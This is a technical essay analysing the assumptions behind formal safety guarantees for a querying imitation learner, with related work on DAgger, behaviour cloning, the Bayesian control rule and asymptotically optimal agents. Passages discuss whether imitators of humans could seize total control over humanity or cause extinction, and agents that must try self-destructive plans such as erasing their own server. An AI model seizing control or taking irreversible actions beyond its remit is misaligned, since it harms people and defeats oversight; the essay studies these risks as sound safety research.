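Theorems 1, 3, 4 and 5 are best read as qualitative results. They show that an imitator can ask for help less and less often and, with high probability, come to choose as the demonstrator does, even in an environment that never restarts. According to Cohen and colleagues, no earlier formal work had shown this. Theorem 2 and the $(1 + \theta)$ inequality give usable numbers, and together they protect best against actions that the demonstrator would never take.

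Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $w$ "disappointing" and do not know whether a better rate is possible. They suggest, informally, that the program could begin with a run of consecutive queries and treat the resulting posterior as its new prior. The true policy's weight would grow exponentially during this phase if many candidate policies made wrong predictions early, but would hardly grow if each wrong policy erred only once, at a different step. In the announcement they write that the bounds "could be made much tighter". When a commenter asked whether the probability of catastrophe could be limited to just above the demonstrator's, Cohen replied that he had not proved it but was 75% confident that the weakness lay in the proof technique and not in the algorithm. The travel agency example is consistent with that view but too simple to confirm it.

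The paper identifies two requirements as its main weaknesses. The hypothesis class must contain the demonstrator's true policy, which the paper concedes is unrealistic in many contexts, and someone must choose $\alpha$ well. Choosing $\alpha$ requires an estimate of $w$, the prior weight of the true policy. Nobody can write that policy down, and the paper gives no general guidance on making the estimate. If the estimate is much too high, $\alpha$ will be too large. The program will then query less and look more competent, but its top set may not contain the true policy.

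## What the proofs assume about the demonstrator

These theorems assume an idealised demonstrator who meets four conditions, none of which real people meet exactly. Her policy is on the program's list of candidates, someone can estimate its prior weight, she decides from the same history that the program receives, and she answers every query from the program.

### When her policy is not in the class

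Suppose a driver takes the same road every morning and brakes before a certain bend exactly when the road is icy, which happens on 1% of days. The imitator receives the temperature and everything else she can see. But every model in its class gives a fixed probability of braking (1%, 2% and so on) whatever the weather, so none of them describes her.

The posterior settles on the 1% rate because that rate has the smallest average Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth of any member of the class. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that a Bayesian learner's posterior concentrates on such members when the observations are independent. A program that follows the 1% rate fails to brake on 99% of icy days.

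This learner loses 0.010 nats on a dry day and 4.6 on an icy one, or about 0.056 a day on average. If realizability held with $w = 2^{-20}$, the total loss could never exceed 13.86 nats. The learner exceeds that bound after about 250 days and goes on losing about 20 nats a year forever. Anyone who looked only at the average daily loss would probably see nothing wrong.

The learner can also choose this candidate over a safer one, such as a policy that always brakes on ice but also brakes needlessly on some dry days.

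| Policy | Average loss, nats per day | Brakes on icy days | Brakes on dry days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% rate | 0.056 | 1% | 1% |
| Always on ice, sometimes when dry | 0.051 | 100% | 5% |
| Always on ice, more often when dry | 0.072 | 100% | 7% |

If the class contains the constant 1% rate and the policy in the last row, the posterior favors the constant rate by roughly 300 to 1 after a typical year. The break-even point is needless braking on 5.5% of dry days. Bayes' rule compares the policies only by how improbable her choices were under each, with no extra penalty for a crash.

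Asking for help does not fix this, because the program queries when its candidates disagree. Once only the 1% and 2% rates are left in the top set, they agree almost completely on both icy and dry days, and they are wrong about icy days in the same way. On an icy morning the program then drives on without braking with probability 0.98, brakes with probability 0.01 and queries with probability 0.01. The demonstrator would never drive on, so the guarantee against actions she would never take has failed.

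Cohen and colleagues leave open the case where the class contains only a close approximation of the demonstrator's policy. They think it plausible that if the best approximation makes certain bad events unlikely, the imitator will too. That may be right, but "best" needs a definition. If it means closest in divergence, the best approximation in the last comparison is the policy that ignores ice.

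An older method, which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011, does not assume realizability. Its guarantee compares the imitator with the best policy in the class, and Cohen and colleagues note that it requires a bounded loss and an environment that restarts. The method would not help the driver's imitator much, since even the best policy in its class uses a constant rate.

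### When the posterior does not settle

Berk's result is weaker when two members of the class are equally close to the truth. Suppose we remove the middle policy from the discount example, leaving only the policies that grant with probability 0.9 and 0.1, with equal prior weights. Suppose also that the sales rep grants half of all requests, at random. Each grant multiplies the odds in favour of the generous policy by 9, and each refusal divides them by 9. After 100 answers, grants and refusals typically differ by about 10, which puts the odds at around three billion to one for one policy or the other. If the program kept watching her, the favoured policy would keep switching forever.

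The querying imitator does worse because it stops observing the demonstrator. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a policy drops out of the top set as soon as the numbers of grants and refusals differ by three, which takes nine queries on average, or about eleven requests. The program then grants either 90% or 10% of discounts and never queries again. It is certain to lock in a wrong policy because the class doesn't contain the true one. Theorem 2 doesn't prevent this, since it only limits the chance of dropping the true policy.

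An equal mixture of the two policies would have predicted the demonstrator perfectly. But Bayesian updating does not keep the weights equal, and the querying imitator doesn't use the mixture.

In 2017, Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found a related failure in ordinary linear regression. The noise in their data varied from point to point, while every model in the class assumed constant noise. As the sample grew, the posterior moved towards more complex and worse models, even though the class contained a good one. The mixture of bad models predicted better than any of its members, so its good score didn't show that the members were sound. Their remedy is to reduce the weight of the evidence by raising each likelihood to a power below 1, chosen from the data. In the discount example, a fixed power of 0.1 would only delay lock-in, from an average of nine queries to 441.

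Making the class rich enough to come arbitrarily close to any demonstrator does not always solve these problems. In 1986, Persi Diaconis and David Freedman gave examples in which the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, yet the Bayesian estimate fails to converge to it. The $\ln(1/w)$ argument avoids such examples because it requires positive weight on the truth itself, which is a strong assumption when the demonstrator is a person.

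Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, makes this point in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a 2021 post about algorithms that act only when several hypotheses agree. Such an algorithm needs a good hypothesis that it never rules out. But if every realistic hypothesis captures some things about a person and misses others, the algorithm can rule out the best one after a run of events that its competitors happen to predict better. The discount example is a small case of this.

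### Knowing the scale of the prior weight

Even if the demonstrator's policy is in the class, the programmers must set $\alpha$ below that policy's prior weight $w$, which they have to estimate.

Because the weights are proportional to $2^{-\text{length}}$, a small error in estimating the length of the demonstrator's program can void the guarantee. Suppose the programmers want a failure probability of at most 1%, so they set $\alpha$ to a hundredth of their estimate of $w$. If the shortest program for her policy is seven bits longer than they thought, $w$ is 128 times smaller than their estimate and $\alpha/w$ is 1.28, so Theorem 2 guarantees nothing. Seven bits is less than one typed character, and the program might run to millions of bits. The length also depends on the programming language, and Cohen and colleagues concede that there are no clear criteria for choosing one.

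The obvious response is to leave a wide margin, but how practical that is depends on which rivals the program has to eliminate. Each extra bit of margin requires another 0.69 nats of evidence against each rival before the program can ignore it. Suppose the demonstrator answers yes two times in three and the rival policy gives yes a probability of one in three. Each of her answers then provides 0.23 nats of evidence against the rival on average, so a margin of 100 bits requires about 300 more answers. This seems manageable, and in the travel agency simulation, the program still handled roughly 96% of the requests with a margin of about 27 bits. But the proven bound on the number of queries grows by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, and if a rival differs from the demonstrator only once in ten years, the program may never get the extra evidence it needs.

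In the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, one commenter estimated that a correct model of a person would probably have a prior weight of less than $2^{-10^{14}}$. Cohen answered that early data would raise this weight quickly, much as in the proposal to start with a series of queries. But the programmers can't observe the resulting weight.

Other algorithms probably have this difficulty too. Another commenter in the same discussion sketched a different rule for when to query, which also needs a known lower bound on the prior probability of the true hypothesis. The commenter expected any such protocol to have similar parameters.

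### A demonstrator who can be written down in advance

A demonstrator whose policy depends on the learner can fall outside the learner's class, whichever class is chosen. Suppose there are two possible replies, and the demonstrator always computes the probability that the learner's mixture gives each and sends the less likely one. The mixture then gives her actual reply a probability of at most ½, so it loses at least 0.69 nats at every step. If her policy had prior weight $2^{-20}$, the total loss could not exceed 13.86 nats, but it passes that figure by the 21st reply. The same argument rules out any other positive weight, so her policy cannot be in the class.

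Contrarians are rare, but the same problem comes up whenever the demonstrator and the learner each form expectations about the other. Economists met it in repeated games, where each player tries to predict the other and respond well. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that these two aims conflict in many games. If the players' beliefs cover similarly rich sets of strategies, the best response to those beliefs tends to lie outside the sets. Finding a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs over that class became known as the grain of truth problem.

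Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein gave a solution in 2016. They used a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the output of programs that may themselves consult the oracle. Such questions can lead to paradox, as the contrarian shows. The oracle avoids this by answering at random in borderline cases. The learner then predicts each of the contrarian's replies with probability ½. She finds neither reply less likely, so she picks one at random. The prediction is correct and both policies belong to the class. No one can build a reflective oracle, although Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that computation can approximate one.

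Meulemans and colleagues extended the construction to their self-predicting agents in 2025. Each of their hypotheses is a "universe" that describes the agent, its learning and everything around it, including other agents that are learning about it. They again use reflective oracles to build a class that includes all computable universes and satisfies the grain of truth condition, so agents of this kind can predict each other consistently. This removes the logical obstacle for idealised agents, but it doesn't show how to build an ordinary program that has to imitate an ordinary person.

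*Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the worry that an agent inside the world can't model everything, because its models have to fit inside the world too. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen replies that imitation avoids this problem because "the imitator can just be bigger than the demonstrator that it's modeling". He adds that even a learner that had to model the whole world could leave out its own computer, by modelling the world outside on the condition that the computer keeps working.

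The reply does deal with the contrarian. To defy the program's predictions, she has to compute them, and a person can't do that for a program much larger than herself. If the class contains only linear-time programs, the mixture over them generally takes longer than linear time to compute, so a policy that needs the mixture might not belong to the class. She could read the predictions off a screen, but that is harmless if the history records what the screen showed, because "do the opposite of the suggestion" is then a short policy that the program can learn to expect.

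Demski disagrees, objecting in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* that the search would take too much computing power. Even if a brain had only 100 neurons with ten meaningfully different settings each, which is a vast underestimate, there would be $10^{100}$ candidates, and an algorithm that had to compare all of them would need $10^{100}$ times the computing power of one brain. I would not put weight on this figure, because it ignores how fast data would eliminate most candidates. Cohen is right that a larger machine can contain an exact model of a person, as the theorem requires, but Demski is asking whether any feasible search would find one.

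### What she knows and the program does not

The theorems treat the demonstrator's policy as a function of the recorded history. People act on much more than that, such as phone calls, office gossip and facial expressions.

Suppose the sales rep looks up each new client in a credit file that the program can't see. Half of the clients are sound. She ships a trial order on credit to the sound ones and refuses the rest. When a client who has had a trial order later asks for a large one, she always agrees, because she knows the client is sound.

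A program learns from the visible record to ship half of the trial orders and to agree to every large order that follows a shipped one. When it replaces the rep, it chooses which trial orders to ship at random, so half of those it ships go to unsound clients. It then agrees to all the large orders that follow. As a result, a quarter of all new clients are unsound and hold a large order on credit, whereas no unsound client would hold one if the rep were in charge. Yet the program's replies, taken on their own, have exactly the same frequencies as hers.

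Pedro Ortega and colleagues call this kind of error a delusion in *Shaking the foundations* (2021), written in response to the success of large language models. The program wrongly treats its own action as evidence about the situation. When she ships a trial order, that shows the client is sound, but the program shipping one is no evidence of that. They argue that a system must treat its own actions as interventions. In the theory of causation, an intervention is a change imposed from outside, so it carries no information about what came before it.

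The difference shows when a client pays late. Suppose sound clients pay for a trial order late 10% of the time and unsound ones 70% of the time. A program that takes its own shipment as proof of soundness is already certain that the client is sound, so the late payment changes nothing. A program that treats the shipment as an intervention starts from 50%, and the late payment lowers its probability that the client is sound to 12.5%. The second program learns from the effect of its action, which is the only evidence it has about the client.

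The design of Cohen and colleagues only partly avoids this. Their program changes its weights only on queried steps, so it never counts its own shipment as evidence about which policy is hers. But each candidate policy still predicts from the whole history, including that shipment, and "agree to a large order after a trial order" fits every case that she handled alone, so the prediction can be a delusion even when the weights are sound.

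The history includes the query record, which shows who chose each action, so the class can include policies that respond differently to her shipments and the program's. If the class includes the right policy, Theorems 1 to 3 still apply. The program would query after some of its own trial orders, see her open the file and refuse many of the large ones, and learn to do the same. If every policy in the class ignores the query record, the class can't represent this behavior, and the program has the same problem as the driver's imitator.

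Even in the good case, Theorems 4 and 5 no longer apply, because they require fairness, and with a hidden file neither she nor the environment is fair. She refuses more of the large orders that follow the program's trial orders, and those clients pay late more often. A better proof could not restore the guarantee, because the program still ships half of its trial orders to unsound clients, which it cannot distinguish from sound ones using what it can see.

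Ortega and colleagues propose changing training so that the history contains the learner's own actions, along with observations as they occur. At each step, an informed teacher supplies the action she would have chosen at that point, and this becomes the training target. The learner is thus taught to learn from observations while treating its own actions as interventions. The teacher has to choose actions in histories that she would never have brought about, so a record of her past behavior, such as a file of old emails, is not enough.

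*Shaking the foundations* also states that ordinary conditioning causes no delusions if nothing hidden influences both the demonstrator's actions and the observations, and that many practical domains may be little affected. A program that drafts replies from the same documents the rep uses is much safer in this respect than one that lacks the credit file she uses.

The agents of Meulemans and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately treat their own actions as evidence about the world. If two programs are copies of each other, one program's choice is evidence about what the other will choose, because the same computation produces both actions. The sales program's shipment and the contents of the credit file have no such common source.

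### A demonstrator who answers

In the formalism, the demonstrator answers every query at once. She doesn't sleep or go on holiday.

Demski's example in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* is a self-driving car that asks for help just when it needs to swerve. One reply is that an imitator does what the person would do if called in, so if she would crash, the car crashes whether or not it asks. This is true, but the problem is then in how the demonstrator is defined, because the car learns the policy of someone who was not watching the road until it asked for help. A better protocol would warn her some seconds ahead, so that her recorded actions are those of an attentive driver, but it would produce many false alarms.

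Research on practical systems has dealt with a milder form of this. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2021 system by Ryan Hoque and others that starts querying when its estimated error rises above one threshold and stops only when the estimate falls below a lower one. The system makes more queries in total, but in fewer bursts, which suits a human supervisor better.

Many copies of one program may all stop to ask for help at once, a different difficulty that a commenter raised under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. For example, if a product fails and a thousand clients write about it on the same morning, every copy meets the same unfamiliar situation, and one sales rep has to answer them all.

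The company also can't name a date after which it no longer needs her, so someone has to stay on call even as the query rate falls towards zero. Two short programs can agree for an astronomically long time and then differ. Demski points out that for programs up to a given length, no computable function of that length bounds how long two of them can agree before they differ.

### A demonstrator who is safe

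All the guarantees are relative to the demonstrator. If she sends a ruinous reply one time in a million and writes 10,000 replies a year, she has about a 1% chance of sending one in a given year. That error rate is acceptable because she writes so few replies, but a program that imitates her perfectly and answers ten million emails a year would send about ten ruinous ones.

The $2\delta t$ bound also requires the demonstrator to be reliable in situations that no person has ever been in. The most extreme of these, having total control over humanity, has provoked the most argument. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction. Most of the paper rebuts six opposing arguments, but it opens with a simple argument of its own. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and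 very few would accept human extinction if they had, so a program that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of any human.

Critics object that people may have failed to take such control only because they couldn't, in which case the historical record isn't evidence that they were unwilling. Nobody has data on what a person does with that much power, so nobody knows what a faithful imitation would do with it.

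Defenders of the argument reply that an imitator with ordinary human habits would seldom come near total control. Most people with a few million dollars don't take wild risks to turn them into trillions, and people who gain power usually gain it slowly. There would probably also be many imitators, each limiting the others. They add that hardly anyone, however powerful, wants a world without their family and friends.

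The critics answer that plenty of people would take enormous wealth without anyone's consent if they could. They also point out that the first two replies depend on imitators staying about as weak as people. Imitators may well stay that weak, but this is a different reason for safety than having human motives, and it would no longer apply if the systems became much stronger.

I think the critics are right about the data, and Cohen and Hutter are right that extinction would be a strange thing for an imitator of humans to cause. The theorems don't settle the disagreement. They compare the program with the demonstrator acting throughout in its place, with the program's speed and number of copies. Records of a sales rep at her desk don't show what she would do with ten thousand copies of herself. If a person in that position would almost never seize control, Theorem 5 gives a very weak bound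 on how often the program would.

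## What the proofs assume about the environment

The first three theorems of Cohen and colleagues put no conditions on the environment, because an imitator has to learn only what the demonstrator does, not how the environment works. Most other guarantees for imitators require an environment that restarts, such as one where a driving program gets a new car after every crash. Those guarantees don't apply to a program that has only one car.

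### One mistake changes the later data

Supervised learning normally assumes that the cases a program meets in use come from the same distribution as its training cases. An imitator breaks this assumption as soon as it acts, because its actions affect which cases it meets next. Suppose a program has learned to steer from recordings of a driver who always stays near the middle of her lane. If the car drifts towards the edge of the road, it reaches a position that none of the recordings show. The program's next steering command is then less reliable and may take the car further off course.

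Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this effect for tasks split into separate episodes of $T$ steps. Suppose the program errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations the demonstrator encounters. When the program acts on its own, its total error over an episode can be as high as $T^2\varepsilon$, because the first mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps and can lead to errors on up to $T$ steps.

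With $T = 1000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $T^2\varepsilon$ is 1,000, so the bound allows an error at every step. In the actual worst case, where the first mistake spoils the rest of the episode, the program averages 368 bad steps per episode. If it recovers immediately from each mistake, it averages $T\varepsilon = 1$.

Ross and Bagnell proved a bound of order $T\varepsilon$ for environments where mistakes are approximately recoverable. Their method trains the program over several episodes, starting with the demonstrator's policy and slowly changing to the learned one, so the training data come to include the consequences of the program's own errors. They tested the method on a racing game and Mario Bros.

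The 2011 method of Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, usually called DAgger, lets the program act, and the demonstrator then says what she would have done in each situation it reached. The program retrains on all her answers so far and acts again. This turns imitation into an online learning problem, in which a "no-regret" learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. Each round measures the current policy's loss in the situations it produces, so a low average loss means that the program behaves well in the situations its own actions lead to.

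A guarantee that holds with probability $1 - \delta$ requires on the order of $T^2 \ln(1/\delta)$ demonstrations. For 1,000-step episodes ($T = 1{,}000$) and 99% confidence ($\delta = 0.01$), that is about 4.6 million, ignoring constants. The program also has to make mistakes to learn how to recover from them. Mistakes are acceptable in a simulator, and Cohen and colleagues note that a sufficiently accurate one could prepare an imitator for an environment that never restarts. They doubt that anyone could build such a simulator for the sales rep's clients, whose needs are too varied to anticipate.

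### When longer episodes do no harm

The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound often makes behaviour cloning (training only on recordings of the demonstrator) look worse than it is. The bound treats $\varepsilon$ as fixed, but longer episodes also contain more evidence about the demonstrator's policy.

Suppose the class holds $2^{20}$ deterministic policies, including the demonstrator's, and the program adopts one that matches her at every step of 10,000 recorded episodes. A policy that departs from hers in more than 0.19% of episodes would match all the recordings with probability below $e^{-19}$. With about a million policies in the class, the chance that any such policy matches them all is still below 1%. The adopted policy therefore almost certainly matches hers throughout at least 99.81% of episodes, whether they last ten steps or a thousand. If each departure spoiled every step of a 1,000-step episode,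 an average of at most 1.9 steps per episode would be spoiled.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves a much more general result of this kind. It shows that behaviour cloning needs no more data for longer episodes if the total reward in an episode has a fixed range, the policy class is not too complex, and the program trains on the logarithmic loss, the same quantity that the $\ln(1/w)$ bound limits.

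Their result assumes realizability, meaning that the learner's policy class can represent the demonstrator, and experiments suggest that this assumption matters. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) compares behaviour cloning with DAgger on simulated bodies, such as a humanoid and a dog, when the learner cannot observe the full state. The error of behaviour cloning grew strongly with episode length, and DAgger's grew less. Earlier experiments on similar tasks, with a class that could represent the demonstrator, had found little growth. The paper suggests that a misspecified class may be a more fundamental cause of compounding error than too little data.

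### Actions on a continuous scale

The argument about whole episodes holds only if the program matches the demonstrator exactly, which is possible when actions come from a finite list. But a steering angle is a real number, so the program will nearly always be slightly off.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that when actions are continuous, small errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the demonstrator is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that the effects of disturbances die away exponentially. Recordings of the demonstrator show how she steers along her own path but may not show how she would correct a small deviation from it, so a program can fit the recordings closely and still steer further from her path after a small error.

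The result covers every algorithm that learns only from the demonstrator's data and produces a smooth, deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. It doesn't apply if the demonstrator's recorded paths are spread widely enough. It also may not apply if the policy uses past states, changes abruptly, or randomises in a way that depends heavily on the state.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a theorem in which the error can grow like $2^H$ over $H$ steps. At that rate, an error of one part in a million reaches full size after 20 steps. Robots often use a remedy called action chunking, in which the program plans several actions and carries them out before it looks again. The paper finds the same reduction in compounding error for a program that decides at every step using an observation from several steps earlier,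 so the reduction does not depend on making fewer decisions. According to the paper's theory, basing actions on past states is enough to produce it.

Deliberate variety in the training data can also help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) introduces an error at individual states and measures how it spreads. The error clearly shrank at few states, and it often grew at those where the rate could be determined. The paper concludes that designers should train recovery explicitly, by exposing the program to deviations, rather than expect it to emerge from standard imitation learning.

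The proofs for the querying imitator avoid this problem by assuming a finite list of actions. The constant $s$ in the bounds is proportional to the number of actions, so the bounds would be infinite for a continuous range. Rounding steering angles to a finite list would make the bounds finite again, but they would loosen as the list got finer.

### Traps

A trap is a state where the damage from one action is permanent, however well the program behaves afterwards. If the environment has traps, the probability of ever making an irreversible mistake matters more than the long-run error rate.

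Suppose the risky action in the earlier example is fatal. The imitator whose risk at step $t$ is $1/(t+1)$ is certain to take it eventually, while the one whose risk is $1/(t+1)^2$ has an even chance of never taking it.

| Risk at step $t$ | Sum of risks | Sum of cubed risks | Survives 1,000 steps | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/(t+1)$ | infinite | 0.202 | 0.1% | 0% |
| $1/(t+1)^2$ | 0.645 | 0.017 | 50.05% | 50% |

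Both imitators converge to a demonstrator who never takes the fatal action. Their cubed errors have a finite sum, so they also converge in mean cube, the sense used in Theorem 3. Convergence in mean cube therefore does not rule out certain ruin. Neither does a finite sum of squared errors, since the squares of the first imitator's risk sum to 0.645.

Sampling actions from the full Bayesian mixture wouldn't provide much protection either. For a deterministic demonstrator, the $\ln(1/w)$ bound keeps the sum of the risks finite, which rules out the first row of the table. But it only guarantees a probability of at least $w$ that the program gets through her whole sequence of actions without a mistake. If $w = 2^{-20}$ and any mistake is fatal, the guaranteed chance of survival is about one in a million.

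The querying imitator's minimum rule ensures that, while the demonstrator's policy is in the top set, the imitator has exactly zero risk at every step of taking an action she would never take. Its safety from such actions therefore doesn't depend on a small risk shrinking fast enough. The rule doesn't protect against fatal mistakes that the demonstrator makes at a steady rate, however low, because even a perfect imitator would eventually make one.

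### Trying out policies in proportion to belief

An agent can also approach an expert's behaviour without watching the expert. Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, proposed the Bayesian control rule. The designer supplies a set of "operation modes", each of which pairs a hypothesis about the environment with a policy that suits that environment. The agent's task is to end up acting like the policy for the environment it is actually in.

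At each step, the agent samples a mode from the posterior and takes the action given by that mode's policy. It then updates the posterior based on how well each hypothesis predicted the next observation, treating its own action as an intervention. If the posterior gives one mode probability 0.7 and another 0.3, the agent follows their policies about 70% and 30% of the time until new evidence changes the weights.

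Ortega and Braun point out that the Bayesian control rule does not converge in general. They prove convergence for a finite set of modes under two further conditions, boundedness and consistency. *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) gives a shorter account of the same proof.

Boundedness concerns the evidence against a wrong mode $m$. If $m^*$ is the true mode, the total evidence after $t$ steps is

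$$d_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \ln \frac{P(o_k \mid m^*, \text{history})}{P(o_k \mid m, \text{history})},$$

where the history includes the latest action. If $d_t$ grows without limit, the posterior weight of $m$ goes to zero. But how fast it grows depends on which policies the agent has been following, and the agent chooses these at random. Boundedness requires the evidence collected under each policy, over any set of steps, to stay within a fixed distance of its average with high probability. Ortega and Braun call this condition "akin to ergodicity". In an ergodic environment, an agent can always get from any state to any other, so it can recover from every mistake.

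Traps can violate the boundedness assumption. Suppose that in some runs the agent falls into a trap where every mode predicts the same observations, while in others it avoids the trap and keeps receiving evidence. The total evidence then stops growing in the first group of runs and grows without limit in the second, so it cannot stay within a fixed distance of its average in both.

Taken literally, boundedness also excludes some harmless environments. Suppose a light is green 60% of the time whatever the agent does, and a rival mode predicts 40%. After 10,000 observations, the average evidence against the rival is 811 nats, and a typical run deviates from this average by about 40, so the agent can easily tell the modes apart. But the typical deviation grows like the square root of the number of observations and eventually exceeds any fixed bound. Boundedness is sufficient for convergence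 but much stronger than necessary.

If two modes can't be told apart under the true mode's policy, consistency requires that they eventually prescribe the same behaviour. Suppose two modes agree about the north and south roads and differ only about a back road. One prescribes the north road and the other the south, so the agent never sees the back road. It therefore never learns which mode is right and keeps switching between them. Ortega and Braun argue that a consistent designer wouldn't create this problem, because modes that agree about the preferred part of the environment should lead to the same choice there.

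The Bayesian control rule can also converge very slowly. In one example environment, a reward arrives only after $k$ identical actions in a row. The action must be A in one version and B in the other, and the agent doesn't know which version it is in. An agent that plans ahead repeats one action and finds out after $k$ steps. The Bayesian control rule chooses between A and B at random until it produces a long enough run, which takes about $2^k$ steps. With $k = 20$, the planner needs 20 steps and the rule needs about a million. If $k$ grows with time as $10\sqrt{t}$, the planner still needs only 100 steps, but the rule's chance of ever producing a long enough run is below $10^{-28}$.

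When traps exist, drawing modes at random is also dangerous. Suppose a mode with posterior weight 0.01 recommends an action that is fatal unless the mode's hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is false, but only taking the action would reveal this. The rule takes the action with probability 0.01 at every step, regardless of how bad the outcome would be. It therefore has a 63% chance of taking the action within 100 steps and is certain to take it eventually.

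### An optimality guarantee that implies danger

The Bayesian control rule is closely related to Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis about the environment from its posterior and acts optimally under that hypothesis. One version, which keeps successive hypotheses for longer and longer periods, has a convergence guarantee in every environment whose probabilities a program can compute, including environments with traps.

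Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that such a guarantee is itself a source of danger. They study agents that seek reward, where the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. The value $V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)$ is the average future reward that policy $\pi$ expects in environment $\nu$ after history $h$, with later rewards counting for less. The optimal value $V^{*}_{\nu}(h)$ is the highest that any policy can achieve from there. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$,

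$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad \text{with probability } 1.$$

A weakly asymptotically optimal agent only has to close this gap on average over time. Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal. Inq, an agent that explores when it expects to learn a lot, is strongly asymptotically optimal under ordinary discounting.

The definition compares the agent's performance with the best any policy could do from the agent's current position. An agent in a trap where every action earns no reward therefore counts as optimal.

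The paper's main theorem applies to any event. If the true environment offers no way to approach maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 a strongly asymptotically optimal agent either causes the event or reaches a point after which the event is inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if no recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least some minimum probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's term, "incapacitated".

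The proof first shows that the agent must try every plan infinitely many times. Suppose it carries out some fixed plan, such as erasing its own server, only five times although the opportunity keeps recurring. Consider a second environment that is identical to the true one until the sixth attempt, after which every reward is maximal forever. The agent would have the same history in both environments, so in the second it would keep passing up a plan with the highest possible value and would not be asymptotically optimal. This contradicts the guarantee, which covers the second environment because that environment is computable.

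Repeated attempts then make the agent's destruction almost certain. If a plan destroys the agent with probability at least 1% each time, the agent's chance of surviving is at most 37% after 100 attempts and at most about 0.004% after 1,000. A similar argument covers weakly asymptotically optimal agents when the opportunities make up a positive fraction of all steps.

One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out forever, but he never tested it, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to settle such a question.

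A cautious Bayesian agent may stop exploring and miss a large reward, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The paper describes an agent that gets a reward of ½ for a safe action, while another action gives 0 now but might start giving 1 at some unknown time. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never give a reward rises to about 99%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying it.

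The theorem is narrower than its title might suggest. It covers only agents with a guarantee in every computable environment, so a designer can avoid its conclusion by ruling out some environments beforehand. The conclusion also holds if people remove every opportunity for the agent to destroy itself, in which case the agent is "incapacitated" but may be perfectly healthy. Cohen, Catt and Hutter compare this to parents making a child's surroundings safe enough to explore while the child learns which risks to avoid.

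An imitator doesn't face this problem, because it tries to match the demonstrator's behaviour rather than find the best possible behaviour. It has no reason to test an action that the demonstrator never takes.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen, Catt and Hutter also describe an agent called Mentee, which seeks reward but never explores on its own. It lets a mentor choose the action at some steps and otherwise takes the action it currently believes is best. It keeps one posterior over environments and another over the mentor's policy. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor for a while, the more likely it is to hand over control.

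The proof assumes that the mentor's policy is in the agent's class, as in the imitation theorems, and that both posteriors start with finite entropy, so the agent has only a finite amount to learn. As it learns, its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. Its predictions about what happens under the mentor's policy and under its own become accurate, and in the limit its value is at least as high as the mentor's.

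Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell held a trap with probability 0.2. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 forever, and reward dispensers were at least five moves from the start. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than the three asymptotically optimal agents in the comparison, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

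The guarantee for Mentee is weaker than it sounds because it compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the agent's current position. The guarantee still holds if Mentee falls into a trap, since the mentor could do no better from there. Mentee can fall into a trap when it follows its own plan, and in the paper's words, "there is no guarantee of the agent's safety on the whole".

Unlike an imitator, Mentee can outperform its teacher, but to do so it has to take actions that the teacher might never take. The minimum rule prevents the querying imitator from taking such actions, with high probability. This restriction limits the imitator's performance but makes it safer than Mentee in an environment with unknown traps.

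### A world that treats person and machine alike

Theorems 4 and 5 assume fairness, so they do not apply if the environment or the demonstrator responds to the record of who chose each action. The sales rep's private credit file is one cause of unfairness, but fairness can also fail when the program sees everything she sees.

Suppose clients learn which replies come from a program. A client then cancels with probability 1% after an apology from the rep, but 5% after the same apology from the program. Over 100 apologies, the rep has a 37% chance of losing no clients, and the program has a 0.6% chance. Even if the program reproduces the rep's wording perfectly, each apology adds about 0.04 nats to the divergence between the two distributions over events. The divergence per step therefore doesn't go to zero, whereas under Theorem 4 it would.

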